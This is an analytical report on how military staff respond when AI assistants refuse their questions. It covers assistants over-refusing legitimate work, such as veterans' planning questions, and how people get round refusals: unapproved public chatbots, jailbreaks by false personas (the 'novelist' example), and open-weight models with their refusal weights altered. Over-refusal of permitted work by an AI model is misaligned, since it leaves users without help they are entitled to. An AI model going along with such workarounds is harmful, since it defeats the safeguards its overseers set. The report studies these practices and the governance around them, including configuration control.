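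The nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications they recorded and for 4.2% of the patients. The researchers warn against reading these figures as the rate of workarounds. The hospitals had built the override into the system and asked for a reason each time, so in many cases an override was closer to an authorised exception. The reasons were often of little use. In about 77% of the medication overrides with a usable reason, nurses said in effect that the barcode wouldn't scan, but not whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault.

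Some of the most worrying workarounds caused no overrides. When a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband on a doorjamb, the computer records a correct scan of that patient, no matter who receives the drug. The record is complete but false, as the planner's chat would be if she said she was writing a novel.

The barcode checks were still worth having. Over a later year, four of the hospitals recorded 23,828 alerts after which staff apparently changed the drug or the patient instead of overriding. A control that people sometimes work around can still catch their mistakes at other times. The same may be true of AI refusals, since some of them are correct.

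The study measured neither how often each workaround happened nor how much harm it did. The nurses knew someone was watching them, which probably made them more careful than usual. The researchers may also have missed workarounds that had become so normal that hospitals treated them as good practice. The equipment is two decades old, although a later review of qualitative studies, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, found that poor fit between the technology and clinical work could still undermine the benefits.

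The comparison with AI has further limits. A barcode check compares two records and is usually right when it reports a mismatch, whereas a refusal comes from a model's training and may have little to do with whether the request is legitimate. The nurses had an override button, but chatbot users generally have nothing like it, which could make workarounds more tempting. A nurse who skips the scan can still read the drug's label, but the planner can't check the assistant's answer by looking at it.

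The research also favors cases in which people used a workaround. Alter's search found no accounts of workarounds that people considered and then rejected, and Koppel's team looked for workarounds, not for nurses who gave up. The share of people who accept an obstacle is therefore unknown. It may be larger for chatbots than for barcodes, because a nurse has to give the drug somehow, while the planner can close the chat and phone an engineer.

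## Moving the work to unapproved AI tools

If a planner's approved assistant won't describe the signs of a buried bomb, she can also ask a different one, such as a public chatbot on her phone or a website that her unit's network doesn't block. A service that her organisation hasn't permitted for official work is an unapproved tool. Security officials often call the use of such tools shadow AI.

Much of this use probably has nothing to do with refusals. A clerk who drafted emails in ChatGPT before he enlisted, and still does, is breaking a rule but not working around a refusal. Even an accurate count of shadow AI therefore wouldn't measure how many people left approved assistants because of refusals.

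### What changes when the user leaves

The first change is who holds the data. ChatGPT Mil keeps what users enter inside its own environment and does not use it to train models, according to Fortune (2026). If the planner types the same question into the public ChatGPT, her words go to OpenAI's commercial service. The terms she accepted as a private customer, rather than the department's contract, then determine how long the company keeps her words and what it may do with them.

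People who use the same company's model may have their data stored in different countries, depending on how they access it. *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg story reprinted by The Star, reports that in January 2025 some Pentagon staff used the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose privacy policy states that it stores user data in China under Chinese law. The founder of Ask Sage, an authorised platform, told Bloomberg that thousands of others in the department were using DeepSeek through the platform, which does not connect them directly to Chinese servers.

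The user also loses track of which model version answers. Nextgov reported that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its list of approved tools after months of security testing. The company behind a public service can replace its model at any time, and it may send different questions to different models. The planner may know only the product's name, and a colleague who repeats her question a week later may get a reply from a different model.

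The government can read exchanges on official tools. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) warns users of that service, which has since closed, that their communications are not private and that the government may monitor, search and disclose them. It makes an exception for privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy. On a public service, the company can see the exchange, but the user's unit may see only that a computer connected to the site. If the planner uses her own phone and a mobile network, the unit doesn't see the connection either.

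Some people may prefer unapproved tools for privacy. Several people who spoke to DefenseScoop when GenAI.mil opened were uneasy about who could see their prompts. Someone with an embarrassing question might use a private account to avoid a supervisor's attention, even if the approved assistant would have answered it.

Switching to an unapproved tool doesn't guarantee an answer, either. OpenAI's public models answered few of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test, so a planner whom Gemini has refused would probably gain little by moving to the public ChatGPT. DeepSeek R1 refused least of the public models tested, but DeepSeek keeps its chatbot's data in China.

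### What staff may type into which tool

US federal rules on AI tools depend mainly on what information the user enters. In a notice of 30 March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives prohibited agency personnel from entering classified or controlled unclassified information into AI systems that are internet-enabled, connect to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or are otherwise connected to environments that lack the necessary accreditation or protection (ISOO, 2026).

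The first of these is probably not meant to rule out approved assistants that search the web, although taken literally it could rule out any assistant that does. The notice also describes "asymmetric" systems, which take in outside information but keep what the user enters within a boundary that an administrator has set, and it calls them common in regulated deployments. An approved assistant that searches the web without passing on users' prompts seems to fit this description.

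The prohibition doesn't cover unclassified information that needs no special control, so the planner's question about buried bombs, which included no route, date or unit, might not break it even on a public chatbot. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 740 Part 1* forbids staff to enter the ministry's information into public AI tools and tells them to use only provisioned or authorised generative AI for work. A British planner who put the same question to a public chatbot would break the second rule, however little the question revealed.

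Canada's Department of National Defence's *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025) tells staff to keep personal, sensitive and protected information out of public tools, and says AI cannot replace legal or military advisers. In response to a public information request of October 2025, the New Zealand Defence Force listed Microsoft's Copilot Chat as the only AI tool approved for all its personnel, with ChatGPT restricted to research. If Copilot refuses a New Zealand planner, she has no second approved assistant to try, whereas an American on GenAI.mil now has two.

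Policies on AI have varied even within the US armed forces, so a sailor and a soldier could use the same tool in the same way and only one of them would be breaking a rule. The Navy already had guidance against using open-source AI for official work when the DeepSeek story broke, while an Army memo of June 2024 had discouraged commands from banning generative AI outright. The Navy later made GenAI.mil its mandated platform, but the Army kept some access to its earlier models, Vincent reported.

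A user can also break data rules on an approved platform. In early 2026 the military's technical authority for bomb disposal warned technicians not to upload restricted material into generative AI systems, whether commercial or Pentagon-approved, according to DefenseScoop's *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data*. The material comes from a partly classified library of procedures for making US and foreign weapons safe. Brian Castner, a former bomb-disposal officer, said other countries would like to know which of their weapons American technicians can take apart.

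It is unclear whether anyone had uploaded any of the material. Internal correspondence reviewed by DefenseScoop suggested that users of the library "may be attempting" to do so, but a Navy spokesperson said there were no known incidents. He also said that the bomb-disposal community was looking for ways to use generative AI on its technical data. The warning is therefore better evidence that officials prohibited such uploads and worried about them than that anyone made them.

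Permission to use an AI tool doesn't cover everything a user might upload to it. In the summer of 2025, for example, Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. CISA is a civilian agency that helps protect US government networks. The documents were unclassified but marked "For Official Use Only", according to Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*. Automated systems reportedly raised several security warnings.

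CISA said its acting director had permission to use ChatGPT, and described his use as short-term and limited, with controls in place, according to Hansen in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception*. The agency blocks ChatGPT by default. It said he last used it in mid-July, but Politico, which broke the story, reported warnings as late as the first week of August. The difference could matter if the exception had ended by then.

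The agency says Gottumukkala had an exception for the tool, which would mean it was approved for him at the time, but this doesn't settle whether the exception covered those documents. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask him why he had sought access, what limits applied, what he had uploaded and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the material. Nothing the agency has said publicly suggests that an approved assistant had refused him anything.

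### How much unapproved use there is

In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for clearances and oversees security at defence contractors, issued a bulletin on shadow AI. The bulletin covers both outside AI services that people use without permission and unevaluated AI features that appear inside software the organisation has already approved. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* noted the bulletin's warning that unauthorised tools could leak data and create other security risks.

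The second form is easy to overlook because the user stays in an approved program. A supplier updates an approved word processor to add a button that summarises documents, and a clerk presses it. Blocking websites wouldn't stop him, and he may not realise that the tool is unapproved, since he could reasonably think that the word processor's approval covers it.

The bulletin attributes shadow AI to people wanting to be more productive. That is plausible, but too broad to distinguish a planner who takes a refused question to a public chatbot from a clerk who likes ChatGPT's prose. The bulletin's statistics come from an industry survey, so they can't show how common either case is in the armed forces. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess the cybersecurity risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, and that assessment might eventually produce better figures.

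The best-known American case is the use of DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. A defence official told Bloomberg that Defense Department staff connected work computers to the company's servers for at least two days before the Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking the site. The next day, some staff saw a notice that the site was blocked, while others could still reach it. The department's experts were still trying to work out how many people had used the service through a browser.

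Some personnel had begun downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations the previous autumn. Security teams didn't object then because the link with China wasn't clear to them. People had been running the software on official machines for months before its Chinese origin led anyone to treat it as a problem.

US senator Budd (2025) wrote to the department's chief information officer that such misuse of applications might be more than isolated incidents. He relied on an earlier investigation of mobile apps, which found a wider problem but was not about AI. Evidence from civilian agencies points the other way. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* found that the Department of Agriculture recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek after blocking it. But that department didn't say how many attempts came before the block, several other agencies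 didn't reply, and people who know a site is blocked have little reason to keep trying it at work.

The clearest case from another country's defence staff is in Australia. The Mandarin's *Defence staff used ChatGPT thousands of times without authorisation* is based on connections to the service, which are a poor measure of how many people used it because one person can make hundreds. The department did not answer a reporter's questions about which connections came before it restricted access and which business needs, if any, it had accepted as reasons to allow some. Some of the connections may therefore date from a time when nothing stopped staff from using ChatGPT. The Australian government had no government-wide advice on such tools at that point.

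These cases overrepresent use that is easy to detect, because officials learned of them when somebody used an official network or triggered an alarm. Someone who photographs a screen and uploads the picture from a private phone would not appear among them, and a person whose request has just been refused might well be more careful than one trying out a popular new app.

### Why people moved to private messaging apps

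Messaging apps are a better-documented parallel. After reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used Signal, a commercial messaging app, for official business, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the department's Inspector General to investigate. One result was the Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), which reviewed seven reports, published between March 2021 and October 2024, on the use of messaging systems outside the department's control.

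The rules were strict. Personnel may not use such systems for nonpublic information, however secure they appear, and may not use private accounts for convenience. An exception must meet all three of these conditions:

- the use is for an emergency or another critical mission need;
- official means are unavailable, impractical or unreliable;
- the use serves the missions of the department or another part of the government.

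If the same test applied to AI tools, the planner would probably fail it, because even if her need were critical, she could still phone an engineer.

The seven reports give several reasons people broke the rules. When the pandemic sent staff home in 2020, some used unauthorised video-conferencing apps and their own laptops, printers and phones because their organisations weren't ready for so much remote work. At a logistics site in Romania that moved equipment to Ukraine, Air Force personnel sent official information over public networks from personal devices. Their command hadn't given them the equipment to do the job through approved channels or clear guidance on what was classified.

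Staff at the regional combatant commands needed to talk to foreign partners, and the department's tools did not meet all their needs. In these cases the official tools were missing or inadequate, and people found others to get the work done. The planner does something similar when her assistant refuses.

Other cases had less to do with need, and some personnel chose apps because they looked secure. The director of the Defense Digital Service, a technology team in the Pentagon, regularly used an unauthorised app for official business and condoned his subordinates doing the same. Four of his 11 subordinates told investigators there was a perception that people used it to avoid public-records requests and the duty to keep records. Investigators also found that the department let staff download unauthorised apps from public stores and had no comprehensive policy on mobile apps. Easy access and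 weak rules can therefore explain some of the behaviour even if the official tools did not fail.

The office made 48 recommendations in the seven reports, and 22 were still open on 24 September 2025. Fourteen of the open recommendations concerned policies and procedures, and only two concerned giving people suitable equipment, although some fell into more than one group. The number of open recommendations doesn't measure how often people break the rules.

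Nobody has measured how often they do. The DoD Office of Inspector General asked the department's intelligence and security office to find out. That office said it couldn't, citing its limited authority and privacy concerns. It offered to add two questions to a survey tentatively planned for 2027, asking whether leaders and supervisors knew of such use and had done anything about it. The inspectors called this neither timely nor sufficient. Supervisors also see little of what people do on their own phones, and a survey about private chatbots would have the same problem.

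The process for requesting permission was confusing. The department's instruction allowed the heads of its components to approve exceptions but gave no procedure. A 2023 memo required final approval from a senior security official in the chief information officer's office, but a March 2025 revision of the instruction dropped that requirement. The acting chief information officer agreed that people were unsure who could grant a waiver. This uncertainty may well deter some people from requesting one.

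The parallel shows that military personnel will leave an official system that gets in their way, even when leaders have repeatedly told them not to. It is less useful for judging how many would leave over a refused question. Messaging requires two people to use the same system, so a foreign partner's choice of app can force an American officer to use it too. Chatbot users face no such pressure, but they can switch more easily because a public chatbot is available immediately and they don't have to arrange its use with anyone else.

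### Do refusals drive people to unapproved tools?

None of the cases above is known to have been caused by a refusal. The published accounts of the DeepSeek and Australian cases don't include any user's reasons. DeepSeek had just become the most downloaded app in Apple's store, so curiosity would explain a two-day burst of use at least as well as refusals would. The acting head of CISA received his exception as part of an effort to explore AI tools.

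Habit, or ignorance of the approved tools, is a better-supported explanation than refusals, which can't have driven away people who didn't know those tools existed. Some troops told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that for administrative work they had only ever used public models, although the department already had its own assistants. Personnel also said that heavy advertising had made GenAI.mil better known than those older tools.

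Missing features may also lead personnel to use unapproved tools. They were an early complaint about GenAI.mil, and a defence official said people were furious that it could do less than NIPRGPT. The official didn't say that anyone had gone to a public chatbot.

Slow approval of better tools is a more plausible reason for people to turn to unapproved AI than slow replies, which no public evidence shows have driven anyone away from approved tools. GenAI.mil long offered only Gemini, while anyone with a phone could use several competing assistants. People who want a particular model may not wait for its approval. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, the chief executive of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

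The closest thing to a natural experiment came when the Army blocked access to NIPRGPT in April 2025, partly because a survey of soldiers had revealed uses that put Army data at risk. Gabriel Chiulli, the technology official who made the decision, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that guidance alone would not have worked because "Soldiers will soldier" and will use whatever is useful if they can reach the website. He said NIPRGPT's home page had so many dos and don'ts that users might not know what they were allowed to do. Chiulli was explaining his own decision, and he didn't say how many soldiers moved to another service after the block.

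The second case is Anthropic's Claude, which many Pentagon staff preferred to its rivals. In March 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to phase it out over six months, and in late August a federal judge struck down the designation that the order was based on. The contract dispute behind the order was not about Claude refusing individual users.

When people faced losing a tool they liked, some delayed replacing it because they were building automated workflows with it. Others prepared to return to it if the dispute ended. One official said that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it, and that some had gone back to searching large data sets by hand with programs such as Excel. None of the people quoted described moving the work to a private account, though they might not have admitted it to a reporter, even anonymously. Still, the case shows that people who lose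 an AI tool can also work without one.

Apart from DeepSeek, ChatGPT is the service that appears most often in the reported cases, and OpenAI's models were among the most likely to refuse the veterans' questions. If refusals were the main reason for leaving approved tools, people should tend to move to services that refuse less. The pattern counts only slightly against that explanation, because some of the cases are older than the models tested and users can't know in advance which service will answer.

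To show that refusals cause people to switch to unapproved tools, an investigator would have to compare how often people switch after a refusal and after an ordinary answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant refuses 1% of 500,000 requests, and that people switch after 20% of refusals and 2% of answers. There would then be 1,000 switches after refusals and 9,900 after answers. About 100 of the 1,000 would have happened anyway, at the ordinary rate of 2%. Refusals would therefore account for 900 of the 10,900 switches, or about 8%, even though a refusal makes switching ten times as likely.

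The result is different for someone whose assistant refuses 29% of requests, as it might for the Special Forces sergeant in the earlier example. In 1,000 of his requests, there would be 58 moves after refusals and about 14 after answers. Refusals would account for roughly 52 of these 72 moves, or 72%. The causal claim could therefore be right about a small group whose work is unusually sensitive, even if it is wrong about the workforce as a whole.

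The comparison could still be skewed, because people who ask difficult questions may also be keener on new tools. It would be more convincing if it followed the same people before and after a change in how often their assistant refused, with its other features unchanged. The expansion of GenAI.mil in August 2026 was not a clean test because it gave users new features and new models at the same time. Network records would also miss anyone who used a private phone, so investigators would need to interview people confidentially and ask what they were doing just before they left the approved tool.

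## Open-weight and modified models

The planner could also download an open-weight model to her own laptop, disconnect from the network and ask the model what signs a buried bomb leaves. The chat window would look much the same whether an official had approved the model or a stranger had altered it.

### What the holder of a copy controls

Small models don't need special hardware. For their 2025 paper on EdgeRunner 20B, FitzGerald and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a MacBook Air, where it produced 23 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. OpenAI's online GPT-5 produced 155, but 23 is still faster than most people read. They argue for local models because an enemy may destroy a data centre or cut the network connection to it, and because security rules keep some classified work off public networks even in peacetime. A unit can therefore have good reasons to run a model locally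 that are unrelated to refusals.

The provider of an online model can suspend a customer's account, but it can't delete a downloaded copy or see the prompts sent to a copy that runs offline. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how much the use of an online model depends on the contract. By September 2026, about 90% of the department's classified work on Anthropic's models had moved to other vendors, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A downloaded model would have kept working after the break, whatever its licence allowed.

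The holder of a copy can also change its weights. A downloaded model runs without any runtime filter on the provider's servers, but it keeps its trained refusals. Rogin and Frankel write in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that many of the advanced systems people can now download have few safeguards. The results of EdgeRunner's refusal test were more mixed. DeepSeek R1 answered most of the veterans' questions, but Qwen 3 32B answered only 28.5%. A planner who downloaded gpt-oss-20b to get around a refusal would probably be refused again.

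Local use can still be recorded. EdgeRunner's product, for example, has logging and export features. An organisation that issues such a product can require its people to keep the logs and hand them in. Someone who installs a model privately has no such duty, and may have chosen to run it locally so that nobody else would see the questions.

### Meta's terms and China's military

The best-known case of a military using an open-weight model against its developer's terms comes from China. In the Reuters investigation *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) described a paper by six researchers at three institutions. Two of the institutions are under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool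 intended to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

Meta's terms prohibited military use. A Meta director told Reuters that any use by China's military was unauthorised. But the company had few ways to enforce its terms on a model anyone could download. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, made the same point about the later Llama 3.

ChatBIT may not have been very useful. Its makers trained it on only 100,000 dialogue records, which a Meta vice president called a drop in the ocean, and didn't say whether it had entered service. TRT World's *Keeping Beijing out of cookie jar* reports that Meta also called the role of a single outdated model "irrelevant" given how much China was investing in AI. Meta may be right about the military balance, but the terms are still just as hard to enforce.

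By 2026 the Chinese military could choose from capable domestic models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), procurement records cited in a US congressional report show that the military sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. It had also explored running Chinese models on isolated internal networks, where their developers could not monitor them.

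A provider that keeps its weights private still lacks full control, because it can close a customer's account but can't recall answers the customer has already saved. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose weights are not public, to train domestic systems.

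These cases are about terms of use, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the researchers were trying to get past refusals. An American company also had no practical way to take legal action against them. A US unit that broke a model's licence would still have a working copy, but its department might well be held responsible for the breach.

### Three kinds of local model

People use "running an open model" to mean at least three practices, which carry different risks.

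An armed force can install an unmodified open-weight model on hardware and for work that an official has approved. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes agreements that open classified environments to several companies, including Nvidia with its open Nemotron models. If the planner's unit has approved such a model for route planning, asking it a question that Gemini refused is not a workaround. The approval has to cover the model as well as the machine, since an approved laptop can hold unapproved software. It also has to be for a particular model rather than a company. Reflection AI joined the same round of agreements before it had released a model, so it had none to test.

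An organisation can also build a military model from an open one and have it approved. To make its 20B model, EdgeRunner trained gpt-oss-20b more than 40 times and compared the results. One version it did not adopt made over six times as many errors on questions about infantry work as the version it chose. Changing the weights can severely damage a model, and testing each version gives an organisation a chance to notice. If an organisation deliberately reduces a model's refusals and the responsible official approves the result, using the model as approved is not a workaround.

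Finally, someone can get a modified model informally, for instance from a public website or a colleague's memory stick. A modified model is an open-weight model with its weights changed so that it refuses less. If the planner uses one without permission to answer the question she was refused, she is using a workaround but not a jailbreak, because she can ask the question honestly. A unit would struggle to detect informal copies, and there is no known public case of a service member using one to get past a refusal.

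The same file could be an approved military model on one laptop and an informal copy on another. For the approved model, somebody has recorded which file it is and what it is for.

### What EdgeRunner lost by removing refusals

In their March 2026 paper, FitzGerald and colleagues altered the weights of EdgeRunner 20B to make it refuse less. They gave 24 altered versions the veterans' 221 questions, ten tests of military knowledge and seven general tests covering science, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions.

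The version they highlight answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0%, and lost an average of 2% on the military tests. Six of the altered versions show how the cost grew:

| Veterans' questions answered (%) | Average change on military tests (%) | Largest loss on one military test (%) | Average change on general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2 | −1.1 | −6.7 | −1.5 |
| 69.5 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 |
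| 79.6 | −4.8 | −16.2 | −3.0 |
| 88.2 | −7.1 | −18.2 | −3.8 |
| 93.1 | −14.3 | −28.0 | −5.6 |
| 82.7 | −34.2 | −46.0 | −10.3 |

The changes are relative to the unaltered model's score, so a loss of 14.3% would take a score of 80 down to about 69. The last row shows the most heavily altered version, which answered fewer of the veterans' questions than some less altered versions did and lost a third of its military score.

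At an answer rate of 93.1%, the losses ranged from 4% on a cyber test to 28% on a personnel test. The three largest were on the tests of personnel work, the C-130 transport aircraft and ground maintenance, which are also the three tests that no military expert had reviewed. Without them, the average loss is about 10% instead of 14.3%. That is still large, but the size of the worst losses is less certain than it appears in the table.

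The averages also make it hard to see that some scores fell while others rose. The version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions lost an average of 2.3% on the general tests, but it did 13% worse on the test of common misconceptions, which includes questions about health and law, and 4.4% better at following instructions.

FitzGerald and colleagues also tested an altered copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B that someone had shared publicly. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, against 41.8% for the original, but its scores on the general tests fell by an average of 12.3%. The copy's outputs had drifted little from the original's on a statistical measure, so a buyer relying on that measure would have underestimated the damage. The copy lost 27.8% on a test of very hard science questions and 18.2% on school mathematics. EdgeRunner's own model showed no significant loss in school mathematics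 at any level of alteration, so one altered model's losses are a poor guide to another's.

EdgeRunner, which sells purpose-built models, regards alteration as a stopgap and losses of 10% to 30% as unacceptable. But the 2% result makes alteration look fairly good, and the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate how well it works. Starting from a different model can give a similar answer rate. EdgeRunner's Mistral-based model answered 63.7% of the veterans' questions without this kind of alteration.

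The experiment's biggest gap is that the researchers recorded whether the altered model answered the veterans' questions, but not whether its answers were correct. The military tests did measure accuracy, but the unaltered model presumably answered most of those questions already. The altered model may know less about subjects it used to refuse to discuss, particularly if its developer left dangerous material out of the training data. Nobody has published a test of whether this is true of EdgeRunner 20B.

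### What the user can and cannot see

A planner who switches from the original model to an altered copy will see at once that it now answers her question about buried bombs, but not whether it has become worse at something else, such as working out how much fuel a patrol needs.

EdgeRunner's researchers read cases that the original model got right and a heavily altered version got wrong. They found no major pattern, such as longer or stranger replies, that might have warned a user. The altered model's reasoning was as long as the original's but more often wrong.

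The planner couldn't reliably detect a loss of accuracy by trying a few questions whose answers she knows. If the original model gets 80% right, a relative loss of 14.3% raises wrong answers from 20 in a hundred to about 31. She would need to put roughly 230 questions to each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming she used separate questions for the two. For a relative loss of 2%, she would need about 10,000 for each. An individual with a patrol about to leave can't run tests on that scale. An organisation can, and it would need fewer questions if it gave both models the same ones.

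A worse model might still be better than one that refuses, depending on what the planner would have done after the refusal. An altered model that is usually right may help her if she would otherwise have guessed, but if she would have phoned an engineer, it may replace a better answer with a worse one. The alteration also affects every other answer that copy gives her, including answers to questions the original would not have refused.

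### Where a shared copy comes from

The planner may not know who altered her copy, what they changed or why. Someone who wanted to remove refusals might have damaged the model by accident. Someone with worse motives could train it to give wrong answers on a particular subject and share it under an attractive name. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to military users, but a few trial questions would probably not reveal such training.

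Companies that use open-weight models can check some of this. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash, an American delivery company, told congressional investigators that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes and allows only secure file formats. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice it changes if anyone changes the file at all. If a downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer published, the file is the developer's. The format matters because some formats can carry code that runs when the user opens the file.

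A hash is less useful for checking a modified model. The copy will not match the original developer's hash because somebody has changed the weights. It may match a hash published by whoever changed them, but that only confirms that the planner has the file this person shared, not who the person is or whether the model is any good.

A product's name doesn't always show where its model came from either. Uren reports that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own model on one from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. The House Homeland Security Committee has been examining the origin of Chinese models and how companies repackage them. According to ChinaTechNews, the committee's chairman and the chairman of the House China committee want a standard that lets buyers identify the model underneath a product. They also want to bar Chinese-developed models from government systems and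 federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. If Congress enacted the ban, a soldier using a renamed copy of Qwen could break it without knowing.

The committees' report warns that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren finds this vague and suspects it applies to any AI system. He is probably right that hidden problems are not limited to Chinese models. But an organisation that downloads a model from a known developer can at least ask them questions, limit what the model may do and keep a record of the exact file. A person who got a modified copy from a stranger may have nobody to ask about it.

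## What testing and configuration control cover

An organisation that approves a model can record which file it approved and check later that people are still using it. This is part of configuration control, the process of proposing, assessing, approving and recording changes to a system. Testing is separate, but the two depend on each other, because a test result is of little use to someone who doesn't know which version it came from. One of them may cover a workaround that the other doesn't.

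### Baselines, change requests and audits

US federal agencies take most of their rules on configuration control from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Configuration Management (CM)*, a page from FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, lists 56 controls and enhancements. Two, CM-2 and CM-3, cover most of what matters for an assistant.

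According to CSF Tools' *CM*, CM-2 requires an organisation to write a baseline (the approved description of a system) and keep it under configuration control. The organisation must also update the baseline at set intervals and whenever someone installs or upgrades a component. NIST's explanation of the control, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, includes operational procedures in the baseline along with hardware and software, so an assistant's baseline can include rules about how people use it.

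Under the control described in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation first decides which types of change need control. For those types, reviewers consider how each written proposal, called a change request, would affect security and privacy. They approve or reject it and keep a record of the decision and the change. NIST's explanation of the control, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, lists testing among the steps and covers unauthorised changes as well as planned ones.

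Suppose the administrator of the planner's platform wants to add a line to the system prompt explaining that some users plan routes for patrols. The change request would give the new wording and explain that the assistant refuses questions these users need to ask. Testers would check whether the line reduces those refusals and whether it also makes the assistant answer requests it should refuse. If the reviewers approved the change, the administrator would install the new prompt and add it to the baseline with the date.

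A configuration audit compares the running system with its baseline. The auditor might read the system prompt, check the filter settings and compare a local model's hash with the one on record. Customers of an online model such as Gemini have no file to hash, so they must rely on the provider's version label. Engineers also do functional audits to check that test results exist for the recorded version and show that it meets its specification.

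*Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011) is NIST's longer guidance on the subject. It includes updates through October 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so readers have to interpret how it applies to system prompts or chatbots.

### What belongs in an assistant's baseline

The model version, the system prompt and the runtime filters belong in the baseline because a change to any of them can alter what the assistant refuses. Settings such as the reasoning mode, which strongly affected how often Grok 4.1 Fast refused in EdgeRunner's test, also belong there.

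Many assistants also search a collection of documents before they reply. If someone replaces a manual in the collection, the answers may change even though the software hasn't. A change request for every new document would be impractical, but the baseline can name the collection, its owner and the people allowed to add to it.

The Pentagon already requires some of this when teams use AI to write software. Since 8 September 2026, those teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule doesn't cover staff assistants, but it suggests that officials consider version records practical.

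It is harder to say whether testing and configuration control cover saved prompts and custom assistants. Vincent reported that ChatGPT Mil lets users build custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant with their own saved instructions and often their own files. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told her that staff can use the product for repeatable tasks such as filling out travel forms. A user who builds a custom GPT is in effect adding to the system prompt and the connected data, which on many systems only an administrator could do.

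Not every custom assistant is an uncontrolled change, because NIST leaves each organisation to decide which changes need control. Nobody files a change request for each formula in an approved spreadsheet program, and a clerk's private assistant for travel forms is much like a formula. An assistant that a whole brigade uses to choose roads is closer to software, and the brigade would presumably want it tested.

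A colleague can open a shared assistant by name without reading its instructions, so she may not know that they describe a job she doesn't have. The instructions also stay in place when the provider replaces the model they were meant for. Three models and 200 shared prompts make 600 combinations, and replacing one model changes 200 of them. The reports of ChatGPT Mil's launch don't mention anyone assigned to test these combinations.

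Most jailbreaks change the input and leave the configuration as it was, so it is too broad to say that workarounds break configuration control. For example, a planner who gets past a refusal by falsely telling the model in one chat that she is a novelist changes nothing in the baseline, unless the baseline includes a procedure that forbids it. If someone shares an assistant whose instructions falsely claim that every user is a novelist, and people use it to get past refusals, they are also jailbreaking the model. In that case, the assistant is an uncontrolled change if the organisation controls shared assistants.

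### Weapon systems and staff assistants

The US rules on testing are strictest for weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds of weapon need realistic testing. Changes made after the initial operational tests require enough new testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The service or agency that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and certification, and with its operators' training.

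Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. They need a new review if their algorithms, missions or targets later differ substantially from what the officials approved. In urgent cases, the officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive this review.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover the planner's assistant. A model that ranks targets is a harder case. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out targets to an operator and prioritising them, but the model would have to be part of a weapon system. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover an AI tool for defending networks even if somebody called the tool a weapon.

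Several writers want the directive to change. In the Stanford policy memo *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, Solomon argues that the directive does not fully address language models that influence decisions before anyone uses force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that carries a target from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead. The CSIS proposal might cover an assistant whose answers feed a targeting system, but probably not one that drafts award citations.

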